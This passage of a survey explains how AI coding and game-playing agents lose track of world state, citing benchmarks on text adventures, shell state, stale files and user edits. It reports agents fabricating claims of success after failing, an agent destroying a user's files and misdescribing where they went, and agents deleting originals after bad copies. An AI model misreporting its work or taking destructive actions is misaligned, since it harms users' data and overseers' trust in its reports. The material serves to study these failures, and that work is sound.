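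| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | 82.3 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | 13.4 |

Solution length only partly explains how well agents did. ALFWorld has the shortest solutions, but agents did better on TextWorld, which gives useful error messages. The 100-command limit doesn't explain the Jericho score, because a player following the known solutions would earn 57% of the points within that limit.

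*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) allowed models 500 commands in each of 25 text adventures by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. At every step, the model received the full history, including its own earlier reasoning, but it had no notepad or other tools. The paper measured progress as the share of essential puzzles and milestones the model reached, because the games' own points often reward side trips.

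Without hints, GPT-5 made the most progress (37.8%), followed by Claude Opus 4.1 (33.9%). With Infocom's official hint booklets in the prompt, they reached 70.0% and 68.0%. The hints made the prompt longer and didn't help the models remember what had happened, so not knowing how to solve the puzzles must have caused much of the original shortfall.

These scores are from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Microsoft's TALES leaderboard still ranks a 2025 model, OpenAI's o3, first, at 58.7% overall. The errors in both studies are more useful than the rankings because they show several ways models lose track of a world.

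### Forgetting, failing to update and failing to explore

An error is a failure of memory if the history contains the fact the agent needs and nothing has changed that fact since. In *Zork I*, the models that Phan and colleagues tested dropped a matchbook in the Atlantis Room but later misremembered the room as the Studio. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* describes a similar mistake in *9:05*, a game about an office worker's morning. Claude Opus got back into the car to fetch a wallet it was already carrying.

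Most models also had trouble climbing down a cliff in *Wishbringer*. They only had to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up, which were all in the transcript. This takes inference as well as memory. If the last move up was east, for example, the first move down is west.

Plain recall is much easier for these models. In one game in TALES, the agent receives a list of commands at the start and has to issue them in order. Nine models scored at least 90% on the 100-command version, yet no model got far in Jericho. Models that did better on this game also tended to do better on the others, with a correlation of 0.83, so the skill seems necessary but not sufficient. The game also gives the agent everything it has to remember in one list, while in a real adventure the facts it needs are scattered among hundreds of messages.

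An agent fails to update when it receives new evidence but keeps acting on the old state. In ScienceWorld, agents often mistyped a command to pick something up, received an error and left the room as if they had the object. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also based decisions on outdated facts, especially late in a game. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each step, and the model's later reasoning sometimes contradicted its earlier conclusions.

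An agent that fails to explore never obtains the information, so a better memory can't help. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent can hold only one object at a time. Agents that already held something tried to pick up the object they needed, got "Nothing happens" and didn't work out why. They could have found out by putting the first object down and trying again.

Repeated actions are harder to classify. Agents in both studies retried failed commands and walked in circles, and Phan and colleagues observed more repetition as the history grew. An agent might try a locked door again because it forgot the last attempt or because it has no better idea. Asking the model what happened the last time it tried the door would help distinguish these causes.

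### A dungeon that took four months to solve

In April 2026, a hobbyist made a new ten-room adventure so that no model could have seen a solution in training. The precaution was reasonable because Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that models had trained on playthroughs of *Zork I*, although even the best agents earned less than half of the available score.

In the hardest puzzle in the new game, a crank rotates a room two rooms away. The agent has to turn the crank, walk to another room and look for a change. Earlier models got stuck in loops at the crank, or assumed the crank was for a diagram on the wall.

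*Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports the first complete solution, four months later. Claude Opus 5 first guessed that the crank moved the foyer's arches, then that it opened a gold lock. It checked both guesses and found them wrong, but on the way back from the second check it noticed that a previously closed passage was open. It finished in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game.

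Earlier agents lacked this kind of exploration, but the model didn't do it from history alone. The harness made it maintain a map, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes and effects. The hobbyist had also adjusted the harness the night before, so we can't tell from a single success how much was due to the new model.

### When a summary can replace the history

To settle whether a model needs a separate record, it helps to say exactly what a good record must contain. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, use a condition they call predictive sufficiency. Write h for the history, a for the next action, o′ for the next observation and ŝ for the summary. The summary is sufficient if, for every history and action,

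p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | ŝ, a)

In words, someone who has only the summary can predict the next message as well as someone who has read the whole transcript.

This requirement is weaker than knowing the true state. In the butler example, even the best possible reader of the transcript gives only an 80% chance that the key is in the drawer. A summary that yields the same 80% loses no information, even though the key is in the butler's pocket.

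The condition is also weaker than the one a full belief state meets, because it covers only the next message. While the agent stands in the hall, no single action can reveal the key in the closed drawer, so a summary that leaves out the key can still be enough to predict the next message perfectly after any action. The summary fails one step later, when the agent is back in the study and about to open the drawer.

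*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by requiring equally good predictions of the next K observations for any sequence of K actions. With K = 2, the summary has to mention the key.

Both papers train textual world models, which predict how a text environment will respond to an action. An agent could use one to compare plans before acting.

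### A summary that nothing depends on

Gao and colleagues prove that good predictions don't guarantee a good summary if the model also has the transcript, because it can predict perfectly from the transcript whatever it writes in the summary, even the same word every time. Their model therefore writes a summary of the history, predicts the next state from that summary alone, and turns the prediction into a message.

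The researchers trained versions of the same models on recorded games from TextWorld and ScienceWorld and compared the facts in each prediction with the facts in the real message. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted facts that are right with the share of real facts that the model found. If a room has ten facts and the model predicts eight, six of them correctly, the shares are 75% and 60%, and F1 is 0.67.

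The table shows the scores of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on the most complex predictions, which required at least 4 facts in TextWorld and 30 in ScienceWorld. The summary scores measure how well the summary captured the facts needed for the next message.

| What the model predicts from | TextWorld, prediction | TextWorld, summary | ScienceWorld, prediction | ScienceWorld, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
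| History | 0.655 | none | 0.565 | none |
| History and summary | 0.693 | 0.425 | 0.561 | 0.415 |
| Summary only | 0.706 | 0.531 | 0.775 | 0.624 |

In TextWorld, the two versions with summaries predicted about equally well, but the version that could still read the history wrote a much worse summary, as the proof suggests it might.

The ScienceWorld result is more directly relevant to the objection. The transcript contained everything in the summary, yet the model that read the transcript did far worse than the model that read the summary, so it must have used the evidence poorly. The gap appeared only on complex predictions. Across all predictions that needed at least five facts, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.783 and 0.781. The model that read the transcript also had simpler training, which may account for part of the gap.

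The best summaries still missed or misstated many facts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot recover anything the summary leaves out.

### Predicting ten steps ahead

In Wang and colleagues' system, the model summarizes the history and then lists only what each planned action would change. A program applies the changes to the summary, so the model doesn't have to rewrite facts that stay the same. Wang and colleagues mainly compare this system with a model that reads the history and the planned actions and predicts the final message directly.

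In ScienceWorld, reading the history scored slightly higher than using the summary at one step, with 97.0 out of 100 compared with 96.4, but the summary led by 89.4 to 79.6 at ten steps. On Jericho's games, reading the history was clearly better at one step, and the summary was better from about ten. On CEO-Bench, which simulates a company week by week, the summary led throughout, and was ahead by 81.7 to 74.8 after ten weeks.

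In one ScienceWorld case, the agent was in the kitchen as of the last message in the history. Its planned actions included going to the hallway and ended with looking around. The model that read the history did not update the agent's location and described the kitchen, while the model with the summary described the hallway.

A summary can also preserve a mistake. The researchers inserted a false expense of $5,000 a week into the summaries for CEO-Bench. A version that fed each predicted summary into the next prediction lost 11.1 points on average, while the system that listed all the changes in one pass lost 1.7.

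Training accounts for much of the system's advantage over the history model. The system averaged 87.4 on CEO-Bench, compared with 81.9 for the history model, but it averaged only 83.5 before reinforcement learning, which the history model didn't receive. Without further training, GPT-5.2 gained about a point from the format alone, scoring 79.2 when it predicted directly from the history and 80.2 when it wrote a summary and changes first.

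Both papers measure prediction but do not show whether better predictions would help an agent finish a game. They also score only what the models write. A model that gives the wrong location for a key might still represent the right one in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier to predict the key's location from those activations. If the classifier were right when the model's answer was wrong, the model would have tracked the key but failed to use that information in its answer.

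### What strong models keep for themselves

Results from the strongest current models suggest that a transcript and a record aren't the only options. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. They require the same exploring and updating as text adventures, though they aren't text adventures themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the harness let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

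Astra also turned the rules of each game into logical statements and invented a shorthand for them. It had no separate belief module, but it built a compact model of the world in its reasoning. This may explain why losing that reasoning hurt its performance so much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly contradicted itself when the harness discarded its earlier thoughts.

Not all models have this ability. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

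Models released earlier in 2026 still do poorly in longer games. The research organization Epoch AI had models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times in a row and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. The harness condenses the history when it reaches 250,000 tokens, after which notes are the only way to keep specific details. Epoch AI found that raising this limit significantly helped only the Claude Fable models, which suggests that a lack of history was not mainly what held the others back.

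## Why coding agents hold false beliefs about their terminal

A terminal is much like a text adventure, because each response shows only part of a larger world. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" when a command fails, but many terminal commands print nothing when they succeed.

The program that interprets these commands is called a shell, and Bash is a common one. A shell keeps information that affects every command, but displays most of it only when the agent requests it.

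### What a shell doesn't show

| Hidden state | What it affects | A command that shows it | What happens in a new shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Where the shell looks for a file when the agent gives only its name | `pwd` | It goes back to the harness's starting folder |
| Environment variables | Settings that programs read, such as a database address | `printenv` | The agent's changes disappear |
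| Activated software environment | Which copy of Python runs, with which libraries | `which python` | The default copy returns |
| Background jobs | Servers and builds that are still running | `jobs` or `ps` | `jobs` lists nothing, though the programs may still be running |
| User and permissions | Which files the agent can change | `id` | Usually nothing changes |

The last column matters when a harness starts a new shell for each command. Every running program, or process, has its own working directory and environment variables. It starts with copies of its parent's, and changing them doesn't affect the parent. If the harness starts a shell to run `cd build`, that shell moves into the `build` folder and exits. The next shell starts in the original folder.

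Suppose a project folder contains `build`, `notes.txt` and `src`, and `build` contains `app.o` and `main.o`. The agent runs `cd build` and then `ls`, which lists the files in the working directory.

| Command | New shell for each command | One persistent shell |
|---|---|---|
| `cd build` | No output | No output |
| `ls` | `build notes.txt src` | `app.o main.o` |

The output of `cd build` is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it where the next command will run. An agent that wrongly believes it is inside `build` might delete the source code while trying to clear out old build files.

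A persistent shell can cause the opposite mistake. An agent that expects a fresh start each time might run `cd build && make` twice. This command enters the `build` folder and, if that succeeds, runs `make`. The second time, the shell is already in `build` and finds no other `build` folder there, so `cd` reports an error and `make` doesn't run.

In *Orchestral AI*, Roman and Roman (2026) describe a framework for building agents with an optional persistent shell. In their example, the agent runs `cd /data && ls`, and a later `pwd` returns `/data` because the shell has kept the change of directory. They argue that this suits language models, because the models learned from examples of people using terminals, where such changes persist. Bin and colleagues note that a persistent workspace lets an agent build on its earlier work but can also carry errors forward.

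### Replies that mislead

Many terminal commands, such as `cd` and `cp`, normally print an error if they fail and nothing if they succeed. But a silent `cp` shows only that it copied the file the agent named, which may be the wrong file.

Each command also returns an exit code, or exit status, which is zero for success. In a pipeline, which passes one program's output to the next, Bash by default returns only the last program's status. Suppose an agent backs up a database with this command:

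```
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz
```

If `pg_dump` can't connect to the database, `gzip` still compresses the empty input and returns zero. The backup file exists but contains no data. An error message may still reach the agent, but a harness that checks only the exit status will record a success. The Bash setting `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails.

Harnesses also shorten long output to save space in the model's context window. One of Roman and Roman's examples limits it to 5,000 characters. If a harness keeps only the beginning of a 60,000-character build log, the model doesn't receive an error message near the end. One developer on Hacker News reported that output was shortened so much it was useless, and that agents couldn't tell whether a terminal command had failed.

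Some programs pause for input, such as confirmation that an installation should continue. A harness that waits for the program to finish will eventually time out. One that returns after a few seconds may show the agent a screen that looks as if the program is still working. In a persistent session, the program may then read the agent's next command as the answer to its prompt. Many programs have an option that skips these prompts, but the agent has to include it when it starts the program.

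### Where failed runs go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how such mistakes develop over a run. It uses Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final state of the environment. The runs covered seven models in three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). After the researchers removed incomplete runs and tasks that lacked results for some combinations of model and harness, 1,794 runs on 89 tasks remained, and 1,184 of those runs had failed.

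Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an analysis of each run, and human annotators checked it against the full record and decided every label. For each failed run, they marked three points:

- the decisive error, which determined that the run would fail
- the point of no return, after which the agent never made a correct recovery
- the first visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return around step 12, and the median first visible sign around step 16. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step, since the difference between two medians can be larger than the median difference. In 39% of failed runs, the two came at the same step.

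The table shows what caused the decisive errors.

| Cause | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|
| **Misuse of available information** | **57.9** |
| Acting on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7 |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9 |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4 |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1 |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7 |
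| **Lack of knowledge or ability** | **32.8** |
| **Obstacles in the environment, and other causes** | **9.4** |

Information counts as "available" here if it is already in the agent's transcript, like an error message it misread, or if the agent could get it by running another command, as it may have to do to correct a false premise. The 57.9% also includes agents that forgot part of the task, which is unrelated to the terminal. Without those, the figure is about 43%, and some of the remaining false premises also concerned the task. False beliefs about the terminal were therefore common, but they did not cause most of the failures.

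Errors were common in successful runs too, and agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of those runs. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Among runs with a signal, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs did they respond before the point of no return. This suggests that responding to errors matters a great deal, though the failed runs may also have involved harder tasks or less informative errors, which could explain part of the difference.

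Responding to a problem is not enough if the agent misdiagnoses it. In 24% of failed runs, agents spent most of the time after the point of no return repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents wasted after that point.

All seven models in the study date from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages may no longer hold. But newer models still use the same shells, and a command that prints nothing gives them no more information than it gave the older ones. The study also left out runs that timed out, so it probably undercounts programs that were waiting for input.

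### A website in the wrong folder

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. It was working in the folder `/app`. At step 2, it ran this command to find the repository and move into it:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

Every ordinary repository contains a hidden item called `.git`. If the search found `./site/.git`, `dirname` would remove the last part and leave `./site`, and `cd` would move there. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it was now inside the repository.

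The agent was still in `/app`. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and over the next 16 steps it wrote the whole website there without an error. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to prepare the files for a commit, and Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

Zhao and colleagues describe the `cd` as having failed silently. But `cd` normally prints an error when it fails, so it more likely succeeded without moving anywhere. A likely reconstruction is:

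1. `find` searched `/app` and the folders inside it, found no `.git`, and printed nothing.
2. `head -1`, which keeps only the first line, had nothing to pass on.
3. `dirname` received an empty name, for which it returns `.`, meaning the current folder.
4. `cd .` "moved" the shell to the folder it was already in.

None of these commands counts as a failure, so the exit status would also have been zero. The agent could reasonably infer from the lack of output that `cd` had worked, but not that the folder was the repository, because `cd` prints nothing for any folder it can enter.

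The agent had another chance to notice at step 6, when it ran Git commands to show the current branch and try to create a new one. The paper shows no output from these commands. Git normally prints an error outside a repository and a confirmation when it creates a branch inside one, so the lack of output should have been suspicious either way. The harness may have captured the screen before the output appeared, or the paper may have left it out.

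A written belief record like ABBEL's would not have prevented the mistake, because the agent would have written that it was inside the repository and continued to rely on that.

### A missing program mistaken for a missing permission

In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a folder called `/srv/shared` for a group of users. It first ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, where `sudo` runs a command with an administrator's permissions and `mkdir` creates a folder. The terminal returned `sudo: not found`, which means only that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it didn't have administrator permissions.

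It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. The `&&` makes the shell run `sudo` only if `mkdir` succeeds, so the error was good evidence that `/srv/shared` now existed. But the agent decided that it lacked permission to create the folder, tried a location under `/tmp`, and eventually set up the shared folder in its own home directory.

At the end, the agent checked the permissions on this folder. They were as intended, but the output also showed that the folder was inside `/root` and belonged to root, the administrator account. The agent had almost certainly been running as root all along. Small isolated Linux environments often run everything as root and leave out `sudo` because nobody needs it. Running `id` at the start would have shown which account the agent was using.

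### The files that Gemini CLI lost

A false belief about a terminal can also destroy a user's work. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity company Cyware, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The AI Incident Database (2025) dates the incident to July 21, 2025. According to an account on Slashdot, Gupta couldn't find the new folder on the desktop.

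*Report 6120* (2025) in the AI Incident Database retells Gupta's explanation, which starts with a `mkdir` command that failed to create a folder. The agent assumed the command had worked and began moving files into the folder. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and only the last survived.

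In its closing message, which Gupta posted, the agent also wrote that `mkdir` had probably failed and that it had misread the moves as successful. Even after recognizing this mistake, it was still wrong about the state of the disk. It wrote that the files were in "an unknown location", but according to Gupta most of them no longer existed.

According to the message, security restrictions also prevented the agent from searching outside the project folder. If that was true, the agent could move files to a place it couldn't inspect. The obvious check was to list the new folder before moving anything into it, but the harness may not have allowed that. Moving a single file first and looking for it would have run into the same restriction. The safe choice then is to ask the user to confirm that the folder exists.

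This is one user's reconstruction of one incident, but similar cases are easy to find. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, collects 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 68% of the 152 reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely post about sessions without problems.

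### Reporting results that the agent never read

An agent can also report a result without looking at it. Suppose it starts a long set of tests in the background with `pytest | tee test.log`, which saves the output in a file. The harness later reports that the job finished with exit status zero. That status belongs to `tee`, so it doesn't show whether the tests passed. If the agent doesn't open `test.log` before telling the user that all the tests passed, it has no evidence for the claim, even if the claim is true.

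Some agents go further and invent evidence. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

A harness can catch the simplest cases because it records every command the agent runs and every file the agent opens. For example, it could flag a claim about test results when the agent never opened the log. Whether an agent understood a log it opened is harder to check.

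### Persistent sessions and checks after actions

A persistent session solves the problem of `cd build` followed by `ls`, but it didn't prevent the mistake with the website, which happened in Terminus2, a harness that uses tmux to keep a terminal session open. Depending on the model, misuse of available information caused 51–80% of the failures in Terminus2, compared with 49–64% in MiniSWE. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the session, but they give no sign that keeping it open makes such mistakes a smaller share of failures.

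Checking the result of an action addresses the mistake more directly. After the `cd`, the agent could have run:

```
git rev-parse --show-toplevel
```

This prints the repository's main folder, or an error if the shell is not in a repository. The check takes one step. Without it, the agent discovered its mistake 21 steps later, so checking would save steps on average even if the agent were in the wrong folder only one time in ten.

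A check has to test the fact that the agent is relying on. In one of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent copied files from a folder linked to Apple's iCloud service and then removed the originals. The copies were empty placeholders, and the user lost 110 legal documents. Checking the sizes of the copies, and not just that they existed, would have shown that they were empty.

Checks also have to come early enough to change the outcome. In 28% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, agents spent most of their remaining steps on checks that came too late.

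A second model could watch for mistakes that the agent misses. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, cut off at different points. When it reported that a run had passed the point of no return, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point when it knew just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. Such misses make sense in a run like the one with the website, where the commands looked normal to anyone who shared the agent's assumption.

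Zhong and colleagues instead changed the file system, the software that stores and organizes files. Their file system, YoloFS, shows the agent which files have changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. It also holds back all changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the task, but the user could still reject them.

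YoloFS would have suited Gupta's case well, because the user could have restored the overwritten files. It would have helped less with the website, because a list of new files in `/app` would have revealed the mistake only if the agent had noticed that they belonged somewhere else.

### Predicting the outcome first

A model can also learn to predict what a command will do before running it. A wrong prediction then shows the agent that it has misunderstood something. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained coding agents to do this. Before each action, the model writes:

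- a one-sentence summary of the current state
- a prediction of whether a test will pass or fail, if the action runs one, and whether the command will exit without an error
- a decision to trust the prediction or to abstain

The harness runs the command and compares the prediction with the result. Ge and colleagues first trained the model on recorded runs with these notes added, then used reinforcement learning. A correct prediction that the model trusted earned a reward α, and an incorrect one cost a penalty γ. If a prediction has probability p of being correct, trusting it earns on average

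pα − (1 − p)γ

The researchers chose a target accuracy q and set γ = αq / (1 − q), which makes the average positive only when p is greater than q. With a target of 75%, for example, the penalty is three times the reward, so a model that is right only 60% of the time gets a negative average if it trusts its predictions. Abstaining also carries a small fixed penalty, to discourage the model from doing it every time.

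The table compares ANTE with two models that had matching training but made no predictions. One reasoned and acted, and the other also wrote a summary of its history. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs. The base model was different for each of the two benchmarks.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 32-billion-parameter model (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 9-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
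| Reasoning and acting | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| With a written history summary | 52.4 | 20.2 |
| ANTE without rewards for individual predictions | 54.2 | 22.5 |
| ANTE | 57.2 | 24.7 |

ANTE solved 6.2 percentage points more of the software bugs and 6.7 points more of the terminal tasks than the model that only reasoned and acted. Summarizing the past helped by only one or two points. This supports the idea that predicting an action's effect adds a benefit that a summary of the past doesn't. The researchers repeated the evaluations but not the training, so part of the gain could come from a lucky training run.

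During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the larger model's predictions of test results rose from 44% to 69%. A version of ANTE also used predictions to choose actions. When the model predicted a failure or abstained, this version generated three alternatives and ran the one with the best predicted result. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.2% to 57.8% for the largest model, and from 46.2% to 48.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

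ANTE's predictions might still have missed the mistake with the website. Before running `cd`, the agent would probably have predicted that the command would exit without an error. If the reconstruction is right, that prediction would have been correct, and the harness would have confirmed it. The false belief would have been in the one-sentence summary, which the training doesn't check. To catch the mistake, the agent would have had to predict which folder it would be in and then run `pwd`.

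## When files change after the agent has read them

When an agent reads a file, the tool result stays in its prompt word for word, even if a colleague, a formatting program or another agent later rewrites the file. The agent can therefore be wrong about a file it read correctly a few minutes earlier.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define the problem precisely. Suppose an agent reads a resource R at step i and receives the observation oᵢ. That observation is stale at a later step j if it is still in the agent's context and

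oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

where readⱼ(R) is what the agent would get by reading R again at step j.

In one example, an agent maintains the code for an online shop. It reads a configuration file in which `FREE_SHIPPING_THRESHOLD` is 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies for free shipping, the agent wrongly answers no.

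Reading the file again would give the agent the new value, but the old one would remain in its context, so the model would also have to rely on the later reading. Earlier models were bad at recovering from such changes. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents Python projects that had changed without their knowledge, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered about 28% of the time.

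### Warning the agent or repairing its context

Liu, Fang and Qian's remedy, Concord, works in the harness:

1. When the agent reads a file, Concord records which file and lines the text came from, along with a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do).
2. When an edit changes the hash, Concord finds every passage in the agent's context that came from the edited lines.
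3. If the change is small, Concord replaces the passage with the new text. If it is large, Concord removes the passage and requires the agent to read the file again.

In the shop example, the agent's context would now show a threshold of 50, as if the agent had originally read that value.

To test Concord, the researchers took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. They saved the documents as files and altered facts needed for the answer, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read an altered passage, the test software restored the original, so the agent's context contained a false fact that was no longer in the file. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

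| Model | No help | Alert | Comparison of old and new text | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert named the changed file but didn't include the new text, so the agent still had to open the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it opened the file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22 cases, the alert arrived only when the agent was already trying to answer.

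The comparison did include the new text, and the agent had to view it before answering. This worked better than an alert but took many more steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it used about 1.08 million tokens, compared with 503,000 for Concord.

Forty questions are too few to show that Concord is fully reliable. If it failed 7% of the time, it would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding on all 40. The test also favored Concord, because the agents could only search files, read them and answer, and every change passed through the one editing tool that Concord monitors. The tested version would miss a change that a user made in a separate text editor.

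Repairing old text also requires extra computation that the token counts don't reflect. If the harness changes a passage near the beginning of the prompt, the server can't reuse its earlier computation for anything after that point.

### When the user edits the code

People often change files while an agent is working. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analyzed a collection of real coding sessions and found that the user made changes in 59% of them.

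The SWE-Touch benchmark tests how agents respond when someone else makes a wrong edit to the code mid-task. It uses 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly all of them, a separate agent wrote a small edit that looked plausible but conflicted with the correct fix. When the agent under test reached the relevant code, the test harness inserted the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who believed it was right. This happened up to three times per task, and the user became more insistent each time.

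The edits lowered the bug-fix rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third without the edits and eighth with them.

Interruptions alone don't explain the losses. When the researchers inserted a helpful but incomplete edit instead, the average across seven models changed by only 0.1 points. They also tested the message and the wrong edit separately on four models. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with working undisturbed.

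| Model | Message only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Still, agents that were told about the edit did not consistently do better than agents whose code was changed silently, so not knowing about the change was only part of the problem.

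The researchers examined 526 failed runs on bugs that the same model had fixed without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still in effect at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with different code that was also wrong.

In one run, GLM 5.1 had to fix a function in the web framework Django that saved a change to the wrong database. The user's edit made the function stop early for every database except the default one. The agent corrected the line that saved the change but left the early stop above it, so the corrected line never ran for the other databases. The user's last message had described the early stop as a safeguard.

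Claude Opus 4.8 made a different mistake on another Django bug. It dismissed the user's messages as an attempt to trick it, searched for the line it planned to fix and found it unchanged. It then wrote a correct fix but never removed the user's code, which was elsewhere in the file.

Deferring to the user is sometimes reasonable. The simulated user eventually told the agent to stop rewriting the edit, and a real user might have a good reason to do the same. The agent could point out the conflict and ask what to do, but SWE-Touch scores only the final code.

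### Outdated bug reports and instructions

Some information is out of date before the agent reads it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix to the code. The agents could add tests or documentation, but the code needed no changes. The five models changed it in 35–65% of cases, even though the fix was the latest entry in the project's history.

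The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

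With the last two instructions, Sonnet recognized about equally often (79.5% and 81.0%) that the bug was already fixed, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instruction explicitly allowed that. In a run described by ETH SRI, the researchers' laboratory, GLM-5 found that the bug was fixed, then invented another in unrelated code and "fixed" that.

Allowing an agent to change nothing can also make it too passive. The researchers gave the same two models 150 projects in which an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete. With only the bug report, Sonnet left the faulty code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instruction allowed them to change nothing, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The models evidently had trouble telling a working fix from a broken one, and the new instruction didn't help them do so.

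Instruction files can go out of date too. Many projects have a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that describes their conventions to coding agents. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which this file contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might require `print` for progress messages when the code used a logging library.

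Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the file to training that gives instructions priority over text returned by tools, which protects agents from hostile instructions hidden in files.

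They then added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents could therefore follow the code when told to, but doing so isn't always right. For example, a team might write `print` in its instruction file because it plans to stop using the logging library.

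*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that outdated lines in an instruction file mattered only when the task led the agent to what they described. When agents used an outdated file path or command, they cited the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of 133 runs.

### Announcing who is working on which file

When several agents share a project, they can avoid some conflicts by announcing their plans. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), agents work on the same files and have tools for claiming a file, releasing it, sending messages and checking what the others are doing. If one agent has claimed a file, the software rejects another agent's claim to it.

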